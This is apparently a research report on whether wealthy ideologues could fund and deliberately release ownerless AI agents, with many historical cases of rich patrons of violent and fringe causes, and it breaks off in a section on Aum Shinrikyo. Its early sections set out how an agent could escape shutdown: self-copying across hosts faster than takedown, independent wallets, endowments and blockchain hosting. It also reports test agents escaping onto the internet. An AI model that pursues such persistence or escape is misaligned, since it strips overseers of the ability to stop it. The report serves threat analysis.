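# Wealthy extremists and the deliberate release of autonomous AI agents

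## Who these actors are and what an ownerless AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions over many steps, such as running programs or buying services. Normally a person or company pays for the hardware, sets the task and can switch the agent off. An ownerless agent keeps running even though no person or organisation can direct it or shut it down. Could a very rich person with extreme beliefs pay for an ownerless agent, and would they want to?

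A billionaire might want to release an AI agent that no one owns, without expecting income from it or planning to steer it later. They would hire engineers, start from a model that anyone can download, set aside money for the running costs, and arrange things so that nobody, including themselves, has the means to stop it. Some well-resourced people have reportedly said they intend something like this, though saying so takes little effort. Each part of the plan can fail separately, and money helps with some parts much more than others.

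### Two tests for a wealthy ideologue

A patron is a person who funds a cause or project from private wealth. Most patrons fund hospitals, museums and political campaigns, and are outside the scope of this report. A wealthy ideologue is a patron who chooses what to fund based on beliefs rather than profit, and who accepts grave harm to other people, or the end of human control, as a consequence or goal of the project.

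A rich backer of lawful fringe politics falls outside the definition. This patron meets the spending test, since nobody funds a party polling at one per cent to make money, but paying for candidates and pamphlets, however odd the programme, doesn't amount to accepting grave harm. Legality is only a rough guide, because the harm test concerns what the patron is prepared to see happen, whatever the law allows.

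A profit-seeking criminal is willing to harm others but not to spend money without expecting a return. Such a person might well run destructive AI agents, but would have a reason to keep control of them to collect the proceeds.

A state-backed oligarch is harder to classify. If officials can tell the oligarch what to fund and when to stop, the spending serves the state's aims, and it makes more sense to treat the oligarch as a state actor. An oligarch who pursues a private obsession that officials tolerate counts as an ideologue if they also meet the harm test. Outsiders will often be unable to tell the two apart.

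A rich cult's money comes from many members, so the word "patron" fits less neatly. Where a leader controls the pooled funds and spends them to advance the cult's doctrine, the leader is effectively the patron. A cult also has members who will work for the cause because they believe in it, while a lone billionaire must pay people to do the work.

It is harder to classify a patron who thinks AI cannot be dangerous and releases an agent to demonstrate this. This patron does not accept any harm, because they believe there will be none, but they do knowingly accept that humans will no longer control the agent. It seems right to count them among these actors for that reason, since the agent will be just as hard to stop whatever its sponsor believed.

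### What money adds to a threat

A threat actor is a person or group with the intent and some capability to cause harm. Security analysts usually add opportunity as a third component. Training material from SANS, a computer security training organisation, compares the three to a detective's motive, means and opportunity. According to *Cyber Intelligence Part 5*, an essay on threat intelligence, a threat exists only where all three combine. The research organisation RAND uses nearly the same components for terrorism, but replaces opportunity with access to chosen targets. According to RAND's *Terrorism Net Assessment*, large, geographically concentrated groups have the intent and capability for very harmful attacks, while scattered individuals and small cells may have better access but less capability and commitment.

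A wealthy ideologue fits neither description because they are one person with the funds of a large group. They also have more opportunity than a bomber, who needs to get near a target, because the materials for an AI agent (a model, rented hardware, a way to pay) are on general sale. Opportunity therefore does little to distinguish dangerous patrons from harmless ones, and most of the uncertainty is about intent and capability.

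*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues, provides a scale for rating these actors' capability. The report examines what it takes to steal an advanced AI model from the company that built it. Its scale has five categories of "operational capacity" (OC), each describing a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five categories.

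| Category | People | Time | Budget | What they already have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover |
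| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus legal cover |

OC3 includes well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees with insider access. OC4 covers the standard operations of leading state-sponsored groups, and OC5 covers the few top-priority operations of the most capable states.

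A billionaire resembles a great power in the budget column but not in the others. The budget ceiling for an OC4 operation is $10 million, or one per cent of a billionaire's first billion, and the richest people could pay for an OC5 operation outright. At their ceilings, OC3 and OC4 operations both have $100,000 per person, and the OC4 staff work for longer, so money per person evidently doesn't separate a criminal gang from an intelligence service. The difference is that the service has the range of professions, the infrastructure and a government that will protect its people from prosecution.

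Nevo and colleagues acknowledge that the scale is a simplification. Attackers vary in funding, expertise, workforce, existing access and infrastructure, but the scale combines these into one number, and each category includes every capacity of the ones below it. That works tolerably well for gangs and states, where these capacities tend to grow together. It fits a billionaire with no staff about as badly as it could, since he or she would rate OC5 for funding and perhaps OC1 for everything else. The same budget also buys a newcomer less than it buys an established state. RAND points out that a state that has already built its tools pays far less for one more attack than the full cost of developing it. A newcomer's ten million dollars must also cover building the tools. Of the 38 methods of attack in the 2024 assessment, eight looked infeasible for anyone in OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4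 or OC5.

In one respect, though, the scale overstates how hard the patron's task is, because it measures the ability to steal a closely guarded model, and a patron may not need to steal anything.

### Models, weights and compute

The core of an AI agent is a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. Developers produce these numbers by training the model on data. Many companies keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and give customers remote access, which they can always cut off. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

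Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that publishing a model is irreversible and that users can remove its safeguards with relative ease. They estimate that open-weight models trail the most advanced ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability. A patron who starts from a published model accepts that lag, but no company can withdraw the model later, which probably matters more for an agent meant to have no owner.

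Compute is the computing hardware and running time that an AI system needs. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also includes software and data centres.) Most software costs almost nothing to keep running, but an agent built on a large model uses expensive chips and electricity at every step, and it stops when the payments stop. The money can come from the agent's own work or from an endowment, which is a fund set aside to cover the running costs, either from the fund itself or from the income it earns.

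### The self-sovereign agent

The most careful definition of an agent that can do without a human sponsor comes from a preprint of March 2026. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that keeps itself going by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces with no continuing human part in its operation. They require four properties:

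- *Operational independence.* The agent uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without a human overseeing it in real time.
- *Resource autonomy.* It can obtain, manage and spend enough money, compute or paid services to continue without a fixed human sponsor.
- *Persistence.* It can move, copy itself or restart on different infrastructure, so that no single actor could easily shut it down alone.
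- *Adaptive capability.* It changes its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing when its surroundings change.

An agent can have some of these without the others, and Qu and colleagues sort the combinations into four levels. A Level 1 agent uses tools and works through long tasks, but a sponsor supplies its accounts and compute and can stop it by revoking them. A Level 2 agent holds its own money, and its expected income at least covers its running costs, but it still depends on one host that can shut it down no matter how much money it has. A Level 3 agent can start new copies elsewhere faster than anyone takes them down, so the lineage survives the loss of any single copy. A Level 4 agent can also revise its own strategies, tools and code as companies and governments respond, and test the changes before adopting them, so its developer can launch it and do nothing more.

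Partial versions of ownerless agents exist. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, and Spore.fun, a project whose agents hold their own wallets and produce successors. They consider most such systems fragile because nearly all the income comes from a single source, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies. In an April 2026 revision, they became more cautious about whether agents could support themselves for long. They based this partly on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, on which the best agents had succeeded 2.5% of the time. That figure dates from 2025 and probably understates what agents can do now, since Casper and colleagues, writing in July 2026, describe agents as increasingly autonomous and capable.

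The four levels describe the progress of a developer who needs the agent to pay for itself. A patron can instead give the agent an endowment large enough to replace the income that defines Level 2, but the endowment can't substitute for Level 3. If an agent has a hundred million dollars but runs on one rented server, the hosting company can still shut it down with a single decision, so the agent has no sponsor but isn't ownerless in the sense used above.

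A developer's control over an agent also depends on who holds its money. Qu and colleagues sketch three arrangements for an agent that makes copies of itself. If all the copies share a wallet with the developer, the developer can cut off their funding. If each copy keeps its own wallet and pays a kind of tax to the developer, the copies run independently and the developer still profits. If each copy has a fully independent wallet, the developer gives up both control and income. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and taxed arrangements to appear first, because they earn the developer money. The spending test is useful here because a developer motivated by profit has a reason to stop short of full independence that a wealthy ideologue lacks.

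An ownerless agent can still have a purpose. Qu and colleagues confine their analysis to agents that pursue a high-level goal set by the developer and never rewrite it. Under that assumption, a patron could choose the goal and then leave. Whether the goal would last for long is a separate question.

### Released, escaped or abandoned

An agent can lose its owner in three ways. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a loss of control scenario in its glossary as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. This definition describes the outcome but not how it came about.

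An agent escapes when it gets out of its owner's control against the owner's wishes. Much AI safety research concerns this case. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), for instance, covers only losses of control that no human intended, excluding those that follow from deliberate design choices. Escape can also be partial. Agents that OpenAI was testing internally once got onto the open internet and into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without anyone's knowledge or approval. They were out of control for a time, but OpenAI remained their owner throughout, and their weights stayed on its hardware, where staff could still have cut the power.

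An agent can become ownerless without anyone deciding to release it. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design, considers agents that run on blockchains, shared ledgers that thousands of independent computers maintain and that no single operator can switch off. If the owner dies or loses the keys, or the group that owned the agent drifts apart, the agent goes on trading and paying its bills. If its money runs out, it freezes, but anybody can revive it by topping up the wallet, even decades later. Hu and Fangting call such agents "feralized", after domestic animals that have gone wild. They expect the original goal to fade too, because nobody is left to notice or correct changes in behaviour, and whatever keeps the agent funded gradually displaces what the owner wanted. If they are right, a patron who releases an agent to serve a cause can't count on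 it serving that cause for long.

An AI agent is deliberately released when a person who could have kept control of it chooses to give up that control. This includes a patron who sets up an agent to outlive them, even if the release happens only when they die. A released agent starts with its owner's help, funds and testing, whereas an escaping agent must get past its owner's defences, probably with no money or preparation. But a release requires someone to plan, hire and pay, and those activities leave traces that an accident would not.

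### From money to release

A deliberate release by a wealthy ideologue takes five steps.

1. **Holding the belief.** The patron must think that an ownerless agent is worth having, or at least worth its dangers. One belief that could lead there is successionism, the view that AI should inherit the future from humanity, or that it would be acceptable if it did.
2. **Deciding to spend.** Plenty of people hold extreme views and never pay for anything on account of them.
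3. **Obtaining the skill.** Some of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, skill learned by practice that written instructions do not convey, so the patron must hire people who have it. That brings in the principal-agent problem: the difficulty of getting hired people to do what the payer wants when the payer cannot judge or watch their work. (The "agent" in that older phrase is the employee, not the software.)
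4. **Keeping the agent running.** The agent needs money and compute after the patron lets go, and some way of surviving the loss of any one host.
5. **Giving up control.** The patron must part with the last means of stopping the agent, and with any benefit that depended on keeping it.

Releasing an ownerless agent requires all five conditions. Three are matters of intent: belief, the decision to spend, and the final surrender of control. The other two, skill and upkeep, are matters of capability. The result of a failure depends on which condition is missing. A believer who never spends only talks about the idea. A patron who spends without obtaining the skill pays staff but gets no agent. If the upkeep fails, the agent eventually stops on its own. A patron who does everything except surrender control has a privately owned agent, which may be dangerous, but a court can order its owner to turn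 it off.

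## Rich patrons who paid for violent and fringe causes

There is no public record of a wealthy ideologue releasing an ownerless AI agent, so the closest evidence is what rich people have done for older causes. Some paid for raids, uprisings and bombings, and others for hate literature and race science. The details that matter here are how much the patron gave, what the recipients could do before they got the money, and whether the patron could still stop them afterwards.

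### Backers of existing groups

In October 1859 the abolitionist John Brown and 21 followers seized the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry, Virginia, hoping to set off a slave uprising. Six Northern supporters, later known as the Secret Six, had paid for much of the preparation. Only two of them were rich: Gerrit Smith, a New York landowner, and George Luther Stearns, a Massachusetts manufacturer. The others, two ministers, a doctor and a schoolteacher, contributed more by raising money than by giving it. Together the six raised a few thousand dollars in cash, and Stearns bought 200 revolvers that Brown had first wanted for the fighting in Kansas. The core of Brown's band came from that fighting, in which he had led the killing of five pro-slavery settlers.

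The six kept little control, and some preferred it that way. Smith wrote in 1858 that he did not wish to know Brown's plans. When Hugh Forbes, an English soldier of fortune whom Brown had hired as a drillmaster, quarrelled with him over pay and started telling senators about the scheme, the six did get Brown to wait a year. Forbes was there for wages, which may be why he was the one who talked. US Marines retook the armoury within two days. Ten raiders died from the fighting, and Virginia hanged Brown and six others. Letters that Brown had left at a nearby farmhouse exposed his backers. Three of them fled to Canada for a while and Smith entered an asylum, but no court tried any of the six. Slavery ended six years later, after a civil war that the raid had helped bring about, so the backers' cause succeeded even though the raid failed badly. Most readers will share that cause, but at least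 the two rich backers still meet both tests for a wealthy ideologue, since they expected no return and accepted that people would die.

The Bolsheviks, the Russian Marxist faction that took power in 1917, had two notable donors from the same extended family of Moscow manufacturers. One of them, Savva Morozov, was a textile magnate who also financed the Moscow Art Theatre. Leonid Krasin, an engineer who worked for Morozov and raised funds for the party, later recalled that Morozov gave about 2,000 roubles a month. Much of this seems to have gone on newspapers. Morozov died of a gunshot wound in Cannes in May 1905, officially by suicide. He left a life insurance policy for 100,000 roubles to the actress Maria Andreyeva, who gave most of the money to the party.

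His young relative Nikolai Schmit, who owned a furniture factory in Moscow, went further and bought weapons for his workers before the rising of December 1905. The army shelled the factory, and Schmit died in prison in February 1907, aged 23. His fortune went to his sisters on the understanding that the Bolsheviks would get it, but the party had trouble collecting it. One sister's husband, himself a party member, kept much of her share. The party arranged a sham marriage for the other sister so that she could legally hand over hers. The total was probably more than a quarter of a million roubles, though estimates differ, and rival Marxists disputed the money for years. Both donors were dead by the time the largest sums arrived, and the party spent the money as it liked and nationalised the Morozov mills after the revolution.

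François Genoud was a Swiss banker and lifelong admirer of Hitler who was well off rather than enormously rich. His own contributions are harder to estimate because much of the money he handled belonged to other people. He helped to manage funds for the Algerian independence movement, supported the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine, and helped to pay for the defence of Klaus Barbie, the wartime Gestapo chief in Lyon. By his own account, he delivered the ransom demand after Palestinian hijackers seized a Lufthansa airliner in 1972, and West Germany paid $5 million. He provided the movements with banking, lawyers and discretion, but they already knew how to fight and he commanded none of them. He took his own life in 1996, and as far as is known, no court ever convicted him for these activities.

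By far the largest sums in these cases went to Syria. Dickinson (2013), in *Financing Extremism in Syria*, estimated from fieldwork and dozens of interviews that private donors had raised hundreds of millions of dollars for the opposition in two and a half years, some of it for humanitarian aid. Much of the money passed through Kuwait, where a 2002 law did not explicitly criminalize terrorist financing. According to The Japan Times' *Private money pours into Syrian conflict as donors pick sides* (2013), wealthy patrons in Gulf cities were helping to decide which of Syria's hundreds of rebel groups could pay their fighters. The best-known fundraisers, however, were preachers who pooled gifts from many people.

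Accounts differ on how much control the donors had. *Playing with Fire*, by Dickinson, describes some who behaved like investors. One Kuwaiti cleric, Shafi al-Ajmi, followed rebel positions on a map of Deir ez-Zor province, and new brigades announced their creation in videos, a few of them under their donors' names. Dickinson adds that donors encouraged the founding of armed groups, which often adopted their donors' outlook, and that this helped to split the opposition. *Brothers in Alms* (Pierret, 2018) describes looser control. The fundraisers were Salafists, followers of a strict form of Sunni Islam, but years of state repression had left few genuine Salafists in Syria to fund, so they weren't choosy about whom they supported. One backer of hardline factions also sponsored the colonel who founded the Free Syrian Army. The fundraisers worked through personal contacts, encouraged Islamic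 symbols and slogans, and tried to shape the factions' politics, but they demanded much less obedience than jihadist organisations expected from their affiliates.

These accounts are reasonably consistent if the donors could influence a brigade's name and professed beliefs but not much of what it did. Pierret's description of the rebel coalitions supports that reading. The donors got the nationwide alliances they wanted, with a clear religious identity, but the member groups were often too scattered to help each other in battle, so the alliances were militarily useless. The Islamic Front, formed in November 2013, was the largest rebel coalition of the war up to that point, but by the following summer it existed in little more than name. Fighters allied with whoever was nearby, regardless of what their donors thought of those allies.

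Donations had reportedly begun to fall in 2013. Dickinson found that ordinary donors dropped out as the war dragged on, leaving the hardliners. The United States sanctioned several fundraisers, including al-Ajmi, and Kuwait took away a popular television preacher's citizenship. Pierret still calls the money a key factor in the rise of Ahrar al-Sham and the Islam Army, the two leading rebel factions outside the jihadist camp. This was probably the biggest effect private patrons had in any of these cases, though the men they funded were already fighting in Syria.

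The case of Konstantin Malofeev, a Russian businessman, is hard to separate from state action. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Oligarch Charged with Violating U.S. Sanctions*, the US Treasury sanctioned him in December 2014 as one of the main sources of financing for Russians promoting separatism in Crimea, and for materially supporting the Donetsk People's Republic, the separatist body in eastern Ukraine. The European Union had put him on its sanctions list in July. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2014/508/CFSP* (2014) lists among its reasons that he had once employed Alexander Borodai, the separatists' prime minister, and that Ukraine had opened a criminal investigation into his alleged support for the separatists. Neither document states how much money was involved. Malofeev has described his spending in the region as humanitarian.

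Whatever Malofeev gave the Donetsk separatists, he did not command them. The District Court of The Hague's *Transcript of the MH17 judgment hearing* (2022) covers the trial over flight MH17, the airliner that a missile destroyed over the region in July 2014. The judges found that Russia had overall control of the separatists from mid-May 2014 and supplied money, arms and trained troops. In a phone call recorded on 16 May, Borodai said Moscow had surprised him by choosing him as prime minister. This evidence suggests Malofeev was more like the state-backed oligarch of the earlier classification than an independent patron, though his role in the weeks before mid-May is less clear. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 charges him with sanctions violations over television ventures and a $10 million bank investment, which the United States seized. Prosecutors believed he was in Russia when they announced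 the charges.

### Patrons who organised the violence themselves

Giangiacomo Feltrinelli inherited one of Italy's great fortunes and founded the publishing house that brought out *Doctor Zhivago* in 1957. By the late 1960s he expected a right-wing coup. He went underground in December 1969 and set up the Partisan Action Groups, a small armed network that he financed and led, modelled on the wartime resistance. It carried out some sabotage and arson and made pirate broadcasts. In March 1972 Feltrinelli died at the foot of an electricity pylon outside Milan when explosives he was apparently placing there went off. Members of the Red Brigades, a more capable left-wing armed group, later said in court that a technical fault had killed him, although some of his friends suspected murder. His network broke up, and some of its members joined the Red Brigades.

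Feltrinelli had more control than any of the patrons described so far, but over almost nothing. Despite his wealth, he was out in a field placing his own explosives. Presumably he wanted to be there, but it also suggests that even with his money he hadn't found anyone better at it.

Osama bin Laden is the best-known rich terrorist, but he was much less rich than nearly everyone believed. For years US officials thought he had inherited about $300 million and was using it to fund al-Qaeda. *Al Qaeda’s Means and Methods to Raise, Move, and Use Money*, by the 9/11 Commission's staff, shows that he instead received about $1 million a year from around 1970 until 1993 or 1994, or more than $20 million in total. In 1994 the Saudi government made his family sell his share of the family company and froze the proceeds. The $300 million is roughly what that share would have been worth to him if he had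 kept it.

Bin Laden also had no business empire to fall back on. Between 1992 and 1996, while he was living in Sudan, he had a reputation for owning 35 businesses there. Several of them were small or unprofitable, and he may not have owned them all. The Sudanese government apparently seized what he owned when he left, and he reached Afghanistan with practically nothing.

The CIA estimated that al-Qaeda cost about $30 million a year to run before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nearly all of the money came from donations, which a core group of fundraisers collected mostly in the Gulf states. Only some of the donors knew where their money was going. Osama bin Laden, widely assumed to be the group's patron, relied mainly on these donations. Two governments had stripped him of his own money by 1996, five years before the attacks, but he could draw on ties to wealthy Saudis from the 1980s war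 against the Soviets in Afghanistan. He controlled al-Qaeda by leading it rather than funding it. He played a significant part in planning each operation, and once overruled his finance chief, who had refused $1,500 for travel to get visas for the 9/11 attacks.

The bombers who killed about 270 people in Sri Lankan churches and hotels on Easter Sunday 2019 included two brothers, Inshaf and Ilham Ibrahim, sons of a wealthy spice trader in Colombo. Investigators identified them as major financiers of the plot, and police said the group had used Inshaf's copper factory in preparing the bombs. There is no reliable total for what the brothers spent. They joined a network already led by Zahran Hashim, a preacher from the east of the island who had spent years gathering followers and who died in the same hotel as Ilham. Police and soldiers broke up most of the remaining group within weeks.

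The Ibrahims belong under this heading because they took part, but they are closer to the Secret Six in that someone else had done the recruiting. They are also the clearest case here of rich people who did not want to survive their own project. The threat of prison or of losing the family fortune would not obviously deter such a person.

### Newspapers and research grants

Patrons of lawful fringe causes have had an easier time. In 1918 the car maker Henry Ford bought a struggling local weekly, the *Dearborn Independent*. From May 1920 it ran an article attacking Jews every week for 91 weeks, and Ford's company reprinted the articles as *The International Jew*. Ford had his car dealers push subscriptions, and circulation reached several hundred thousand, although the paper lost money. Ford had complete control of the paper. When Aaron Sapiro, a lawyer who organised farmers' cooperatives,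 sued him for libel, Ford issued an apology in 1927 and closed the paper at the end of the year.

Ford could not do the same with the book. Publishers had already translated it into German, Nazi leaders had read it with enthusiasm, and its German publisher ignored his request to withdraw it. Ford probably did not expect to lose control of the reprint. Anyone who published a dangerous model and then regretted it would also be unable to take it back.

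Wickliffe Draper, heir to a Massachusetts textile-machinery fortune, founded the Pioneer Fund in 1937 to support eugenics and research on racial differences. In the 1960s he also secretly gave more than $200,000 to Mississippi's campaign against the Civil Rights Act. He died in 1972 and left the fund more than a million dollars. Segregation was defeated, but the research programme continued for decades after his death because the fund legally owned his money and its directors agreed with him. They gave grants mostly to academics who already had university posts and shared his views.

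Neither man fits the definition of a wealthy ideologue very well, because neither clearly accepted grave harm as a consequence of his project in the direct way Brown's backers did. The comparison is useful because both men could hire openly, sign contracts and sue people who cheated them, options that someone who pays for violence gives up.

### A gift with nothing held back

On 8 December 2020 a donor in France sent 28.15 bitcoin, then worth about $522,000, to 22 cryptocurrency wallets in one transaction. CoinDesk (2021) reported the figures from Chainalysis, a company that traces such payments. The recipients included American far-right groups and personalities, and nearly half the money, about $250,000, went to the broadcaster Nick Fuentes.

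Newshub's *Large bitcoin payment sent to far right activists before Capitol riot* (2021) reports that Chainalysis's evidence "strongly suggests" the donor was a French programmer, who had probably died before anyone noticed the payment. An email address had led the company to his personal blog. Law & Crime reported that the blog had been silent since 2014 until a new post appeared on 9 December, the day after the transfer, and that Chainalysis believed he took his own life that day. According to Infobae's *Far right groups get bitcoin windfall weeks before Capitol riot* (2021), a former employer confirmed the death, and the programmer had held a wallet since 2013, so he was likely an early buyer of bitcoin. In August 2020 he had sent $1,600 to Fuentes and smaller amounts to two websites, about $2,200 in all, which was less than one two-hundredth of the December gift.

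The programmer's half a million dollars doesn't make him a tycoon, but he matters here because he kept no control over the money. Smith or Stearns could have refused Brown the next cheque, and the Gulf donors did stop giving. The programmer had no next payment to withhold, and nobody could have persuaded him to ask for the money back. The gift had no known conditions. Schmit's bequest came close to this, but it took two marriages and years of argument to carry out, whereas the bitcoin arrived at once. GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, uses the case to show how uneven rules on cryptocurrency leave room for such gifts, particularly to white supremacist groups, many of which are not on official lists of foreign terrorist organisations.

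The gift's effect is less clear. Rioters stormed the US Capitol a month later, and federal agencies looked into the payments, but the timing alone doesn't show that this money paid for anything that happened there. The money also went to people, who could waste it, fall out over it, lose interest in politics or be arrested. An ownerless agent might fail too, but serving it with a court order would not stop it. The programmer's gift shows that a patron may be willing to give up all control over money. Giving up control over something that keeps acting by itself is a larger step, and I know of no precedent for it among patrons of violent causes.

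### What attacks cost

Ordinary terrorist attacks cost so little that a very rich patron would struggle to spend much on one. The 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph* estimates that the 9/11 plot cost $400,000 to $500,000, of which about $300,000 passed through the hijackers' bank accounts in the United States. The upper figure is 0.05% of a billion-dollar fortune. The 1998 bombings of two US embassies in East Africa cost about $10,000, and the 2002 Bali bombings about $20,000. Al-Qaeda's income rose and fell with the religious calendar, but the Commission's staff knew of no attack that the group had to interrupt for lack of money.

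These figures leave out the training camps, the selection of recruits and everything else that existed before the plots, which is where al-Qaeda spent most of its money. The half a million dollars spent on the 9/11 plot was less than two per cent of a single year's budget, while $10 million to $20 million a year, between a third and two thirds of the budget, probably went to the Taliban in return for a safe haven. Half a million was enough only because al-Qaeda had already spent years and far more money building the organisation that carried out the plot.

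Smaller plots needed less money from patrons. In *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe*, Oftedal (2015) used court documents and press reports to study 40 cells that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. About three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, and only three cost more than $20,000. The most common source of income was the members' own wages, benefits and savings. Nineteen cells paid for everything themselves, 17 combined their own money with outside support, and two relied entirely on outside support. There wasn't enough information to classify the other two.

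Ten of the 19 cells that financed themselves carried out an attack (53 per cent), compared with four of the 19 that had some outside support (21 per cent). With numbers this small, a gap of that size would appear by chance about one time in eleven, so the evidence is only suggestive. Even if the gap is real, outside money may not be the cause. Oftedal points out that self-financed cells were generally smaller, had simpler plans and had no payments linking them to known terrorists. A donor's involvement might itself raise the risk of discovery, but cells with ambitious plans were also more likely to need a donor, and ambitious plans fail more often whoever pays for them.

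The share of cells that were entirely self-financed rose from zero before 2002 to 61 per cent in 2008 to 2013, perhaps partly because financial controls tightened after 9/11. *Funding in Place* (Bauer and Levitt, 2022) finds a similar shift towards local financing among terrorist groups more generally, along with more lone attackers and small cells that fund themselves.

Money can be the limit for attackers who have almost none. In almost a third of Oftedal's cases the cell or its members were short of money, and one man said he agreed to carry a bomb to Britain only because al-Qaeda was paying for a plane ticket he couldn't afford. The bombers of the World Trade Center in 1993 fell short of their aim partly because they lacked the money for a more powerful bomb. But a few thousand dollars would have solved most of these problems, and a patron's millions would add little beyond that. Exotic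 weapons are different, as al-Qaeda learned when it tried to buy uranium and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo learned with nerve gas. Releasing an ownerless agent is probably more like those projects than like bombing a train.

### Did the money create anything new?

The twelve cases in the table suggest that rich patrons mostly pay people who could already do roughly what the patron wants.

| Patron | Known spending | Already there before the money | Control the patron kept | What happened |
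|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret Six | A few thousand dollars, plus revolvers | Brown and veterans of Kansas | Delayed the raid once | Raid failed; no trials of the six; slavery ended in 1865 |
| Savva Morozov | About 2,000 roubles a month, plus insurance money | A party and its press | Could stop paying, until he died | Died 1905; party took power in 1917 |
| Nikolai Schmit | Arms, then a bequest of perhaps a quarter of a million roubles | His workforce; later the party | Some in 1905, none after death | Factory destroyed; died in prison |
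| François Genoud | Unclear | Established armed movements | None over operations | Died 1996, apparently without a conviction |
| Gulf donors | Hundreds of millions of dollars, some for aid | Local rebel factions | Names, slogans, some politics | Coalitions collapsed by 2014; sanctions on some |
| Konstantin Malofeev | No published sum | Separatists, soon under Russian control | Little visible | Sanctions, and a US indictment |
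| Giangiacomo Feltrinelli | Unclear | Scattered militants | Full, over a small group | Died 1972; group dissolved |
| Osama bin Laden | At most some $20 million of his own | Veterans of the Afghan war | Leadership of the whole organisation | Lost his fortune by 1996; killed in 2011 |
| Ibrahim brothers | Unclear | Zahran Hashim's network | Took part in person | Died in the attack |
| Henry Ford | Years of newspaper losses | A local weekly | Full over the paper, none over the reprints | Apologised in 1927; the book went on selling |
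| Wickliffe Draper | More than $1 million | Sympathetic academics | Chose the fund's purpose | Grants continued after his death |
| French programmer | About $522,000 | Far-right groups and broadcasters | None | Died around the time of the gift |

On a straightforward count, the pattern holds in nine of the twelve cases. Schmit, Feltrinelli and bin Laden are the exceptions, because each formed his own armed group. Even they didn't start from nothing, since Schmit's workers were already radical and al-Qaeda grew out of a war in which other people had paid to train thousands of volunteers.

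That last point is also a reason to distrust the count. Anyone who hires people is buying skills that already exist, so every case fits the pattern if it is read loosely enough. A stricter test is whether the patron gained a capability that no comparable group had before. Bin Laden did, since no one had carried out an attack on the scale of 9/11, but it is hard to argue that any of the others did. The Gulf money made some Syrian factions much bigger, but they were fighting the same kind of war as their neighbours. Even bin Laden's case is weak evidence for the power of private wealth, because most of the money came from other people and he needed a government willing to shelter him for five years.

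Larger gifts don't bring more control either. Feltrinelli and bin Laden had real command because they gave the orders themselves and lived with the consequences. The donors who sent hundreds of millions of dollars to Syria from a distance got slogans and some brigades with flattering names. A billionaire who wants an ownerless agent but can't build one is in the same position as those donors, and can expect to get roughly what the people he hires already know how to make.

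### The cases nobody knows about

The sample is lopsided because it includes only patrons who came to light. Brown left his letters behind, Feltrinelli's body was found under a pylon, and the bitcoin donor used a payment system with a public ledger. The Bolsheviks' fundraisers could write memoirs because their side won. The table would omit a careful patron who gave cash to a group that never got caught, one who offered a fortune and found no takers, or one who paid a swindler and was too embarrassed to complain.

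The historical record probably overstates somewhat how often rich patrons funded established movements rather than building new ones. Established movements leave archives, defectors and court cases, so their patrons are easier to find than patrons who tried to build something new and failed. Those failures matter less for judging danger, but without a record of them nobody can say how often such attempts fail. A patron who built a large new capacity for violence and used it would be hard to overlook. The shortage of such cases is therefore better evidence that they are rare than the shortage of known cases is for quiet failures, or for groups that a patron built and never used.

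The attack costs are also biased. In those twenty years, 110 cells were behind the 123 known jihadist plots in Western Europe. Oftedal studied the 49 best-documented plots, by 40 cells, because the others had too little financial information. These tend to be the more serious plots, so the typical plot may have cost even less. But when police broke up a plot early, Oftedal counted only what the cell had spent by then, which makes some plots look cheaper than they would have been.

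Estimates of even a famous patron's finances can be badly wrong. In April 2001 the CIA could not say how much of his own wealth bin Laden had used. More than a year after 9/11, a US Treasury official complained that the department could not say who financed al-Qaeda, though the CIA maintained that it knew more. The $300 million estimate of bin Laden's fortune survived partly because of an inference that seemed sensible at the time. In 1998 analysts reasoned that he could only have established himself in Afghanistan so quickly with ready access to large funds, and they took his success as a sign that the fortune was intact. He had arrived nearly broke and raised the money from others.

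## When rich groups tried to buy weapons expertise

A patron can pay for a bombing by hiring people who already know how to carry one out. Nerve agents, germ weapons and nuclear explosives are harder to buy, because hardly anyone outside a government knows how to make them. Several rich groups tried anyway, and most got little or nothing for their money. They could pay, so they must have lacked something else, which varied from case to case.

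### A cult with a fortune

Aum Shinrikyo started in Tokyo in the mid-1980s as a yoga school. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, taught first that the world was about to end, then that only his followers would survive, and finally that they should hurry the end along. By 1995 the cult had run a biological weapons programme that Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, considers the most extensive yet found outside a government. It also had a chemical weapons programme and for a while sought a nuclear weapon.

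Bleek puts the group's membership in Japan at about 10,000 by 1995. Most followers lived abroad, mainly in Russia. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, gives a worldwide total of 40,000 to 60,000. Only a modest fraction of the Japanese members had cut all ties with the outside world to live as monks and nuns.

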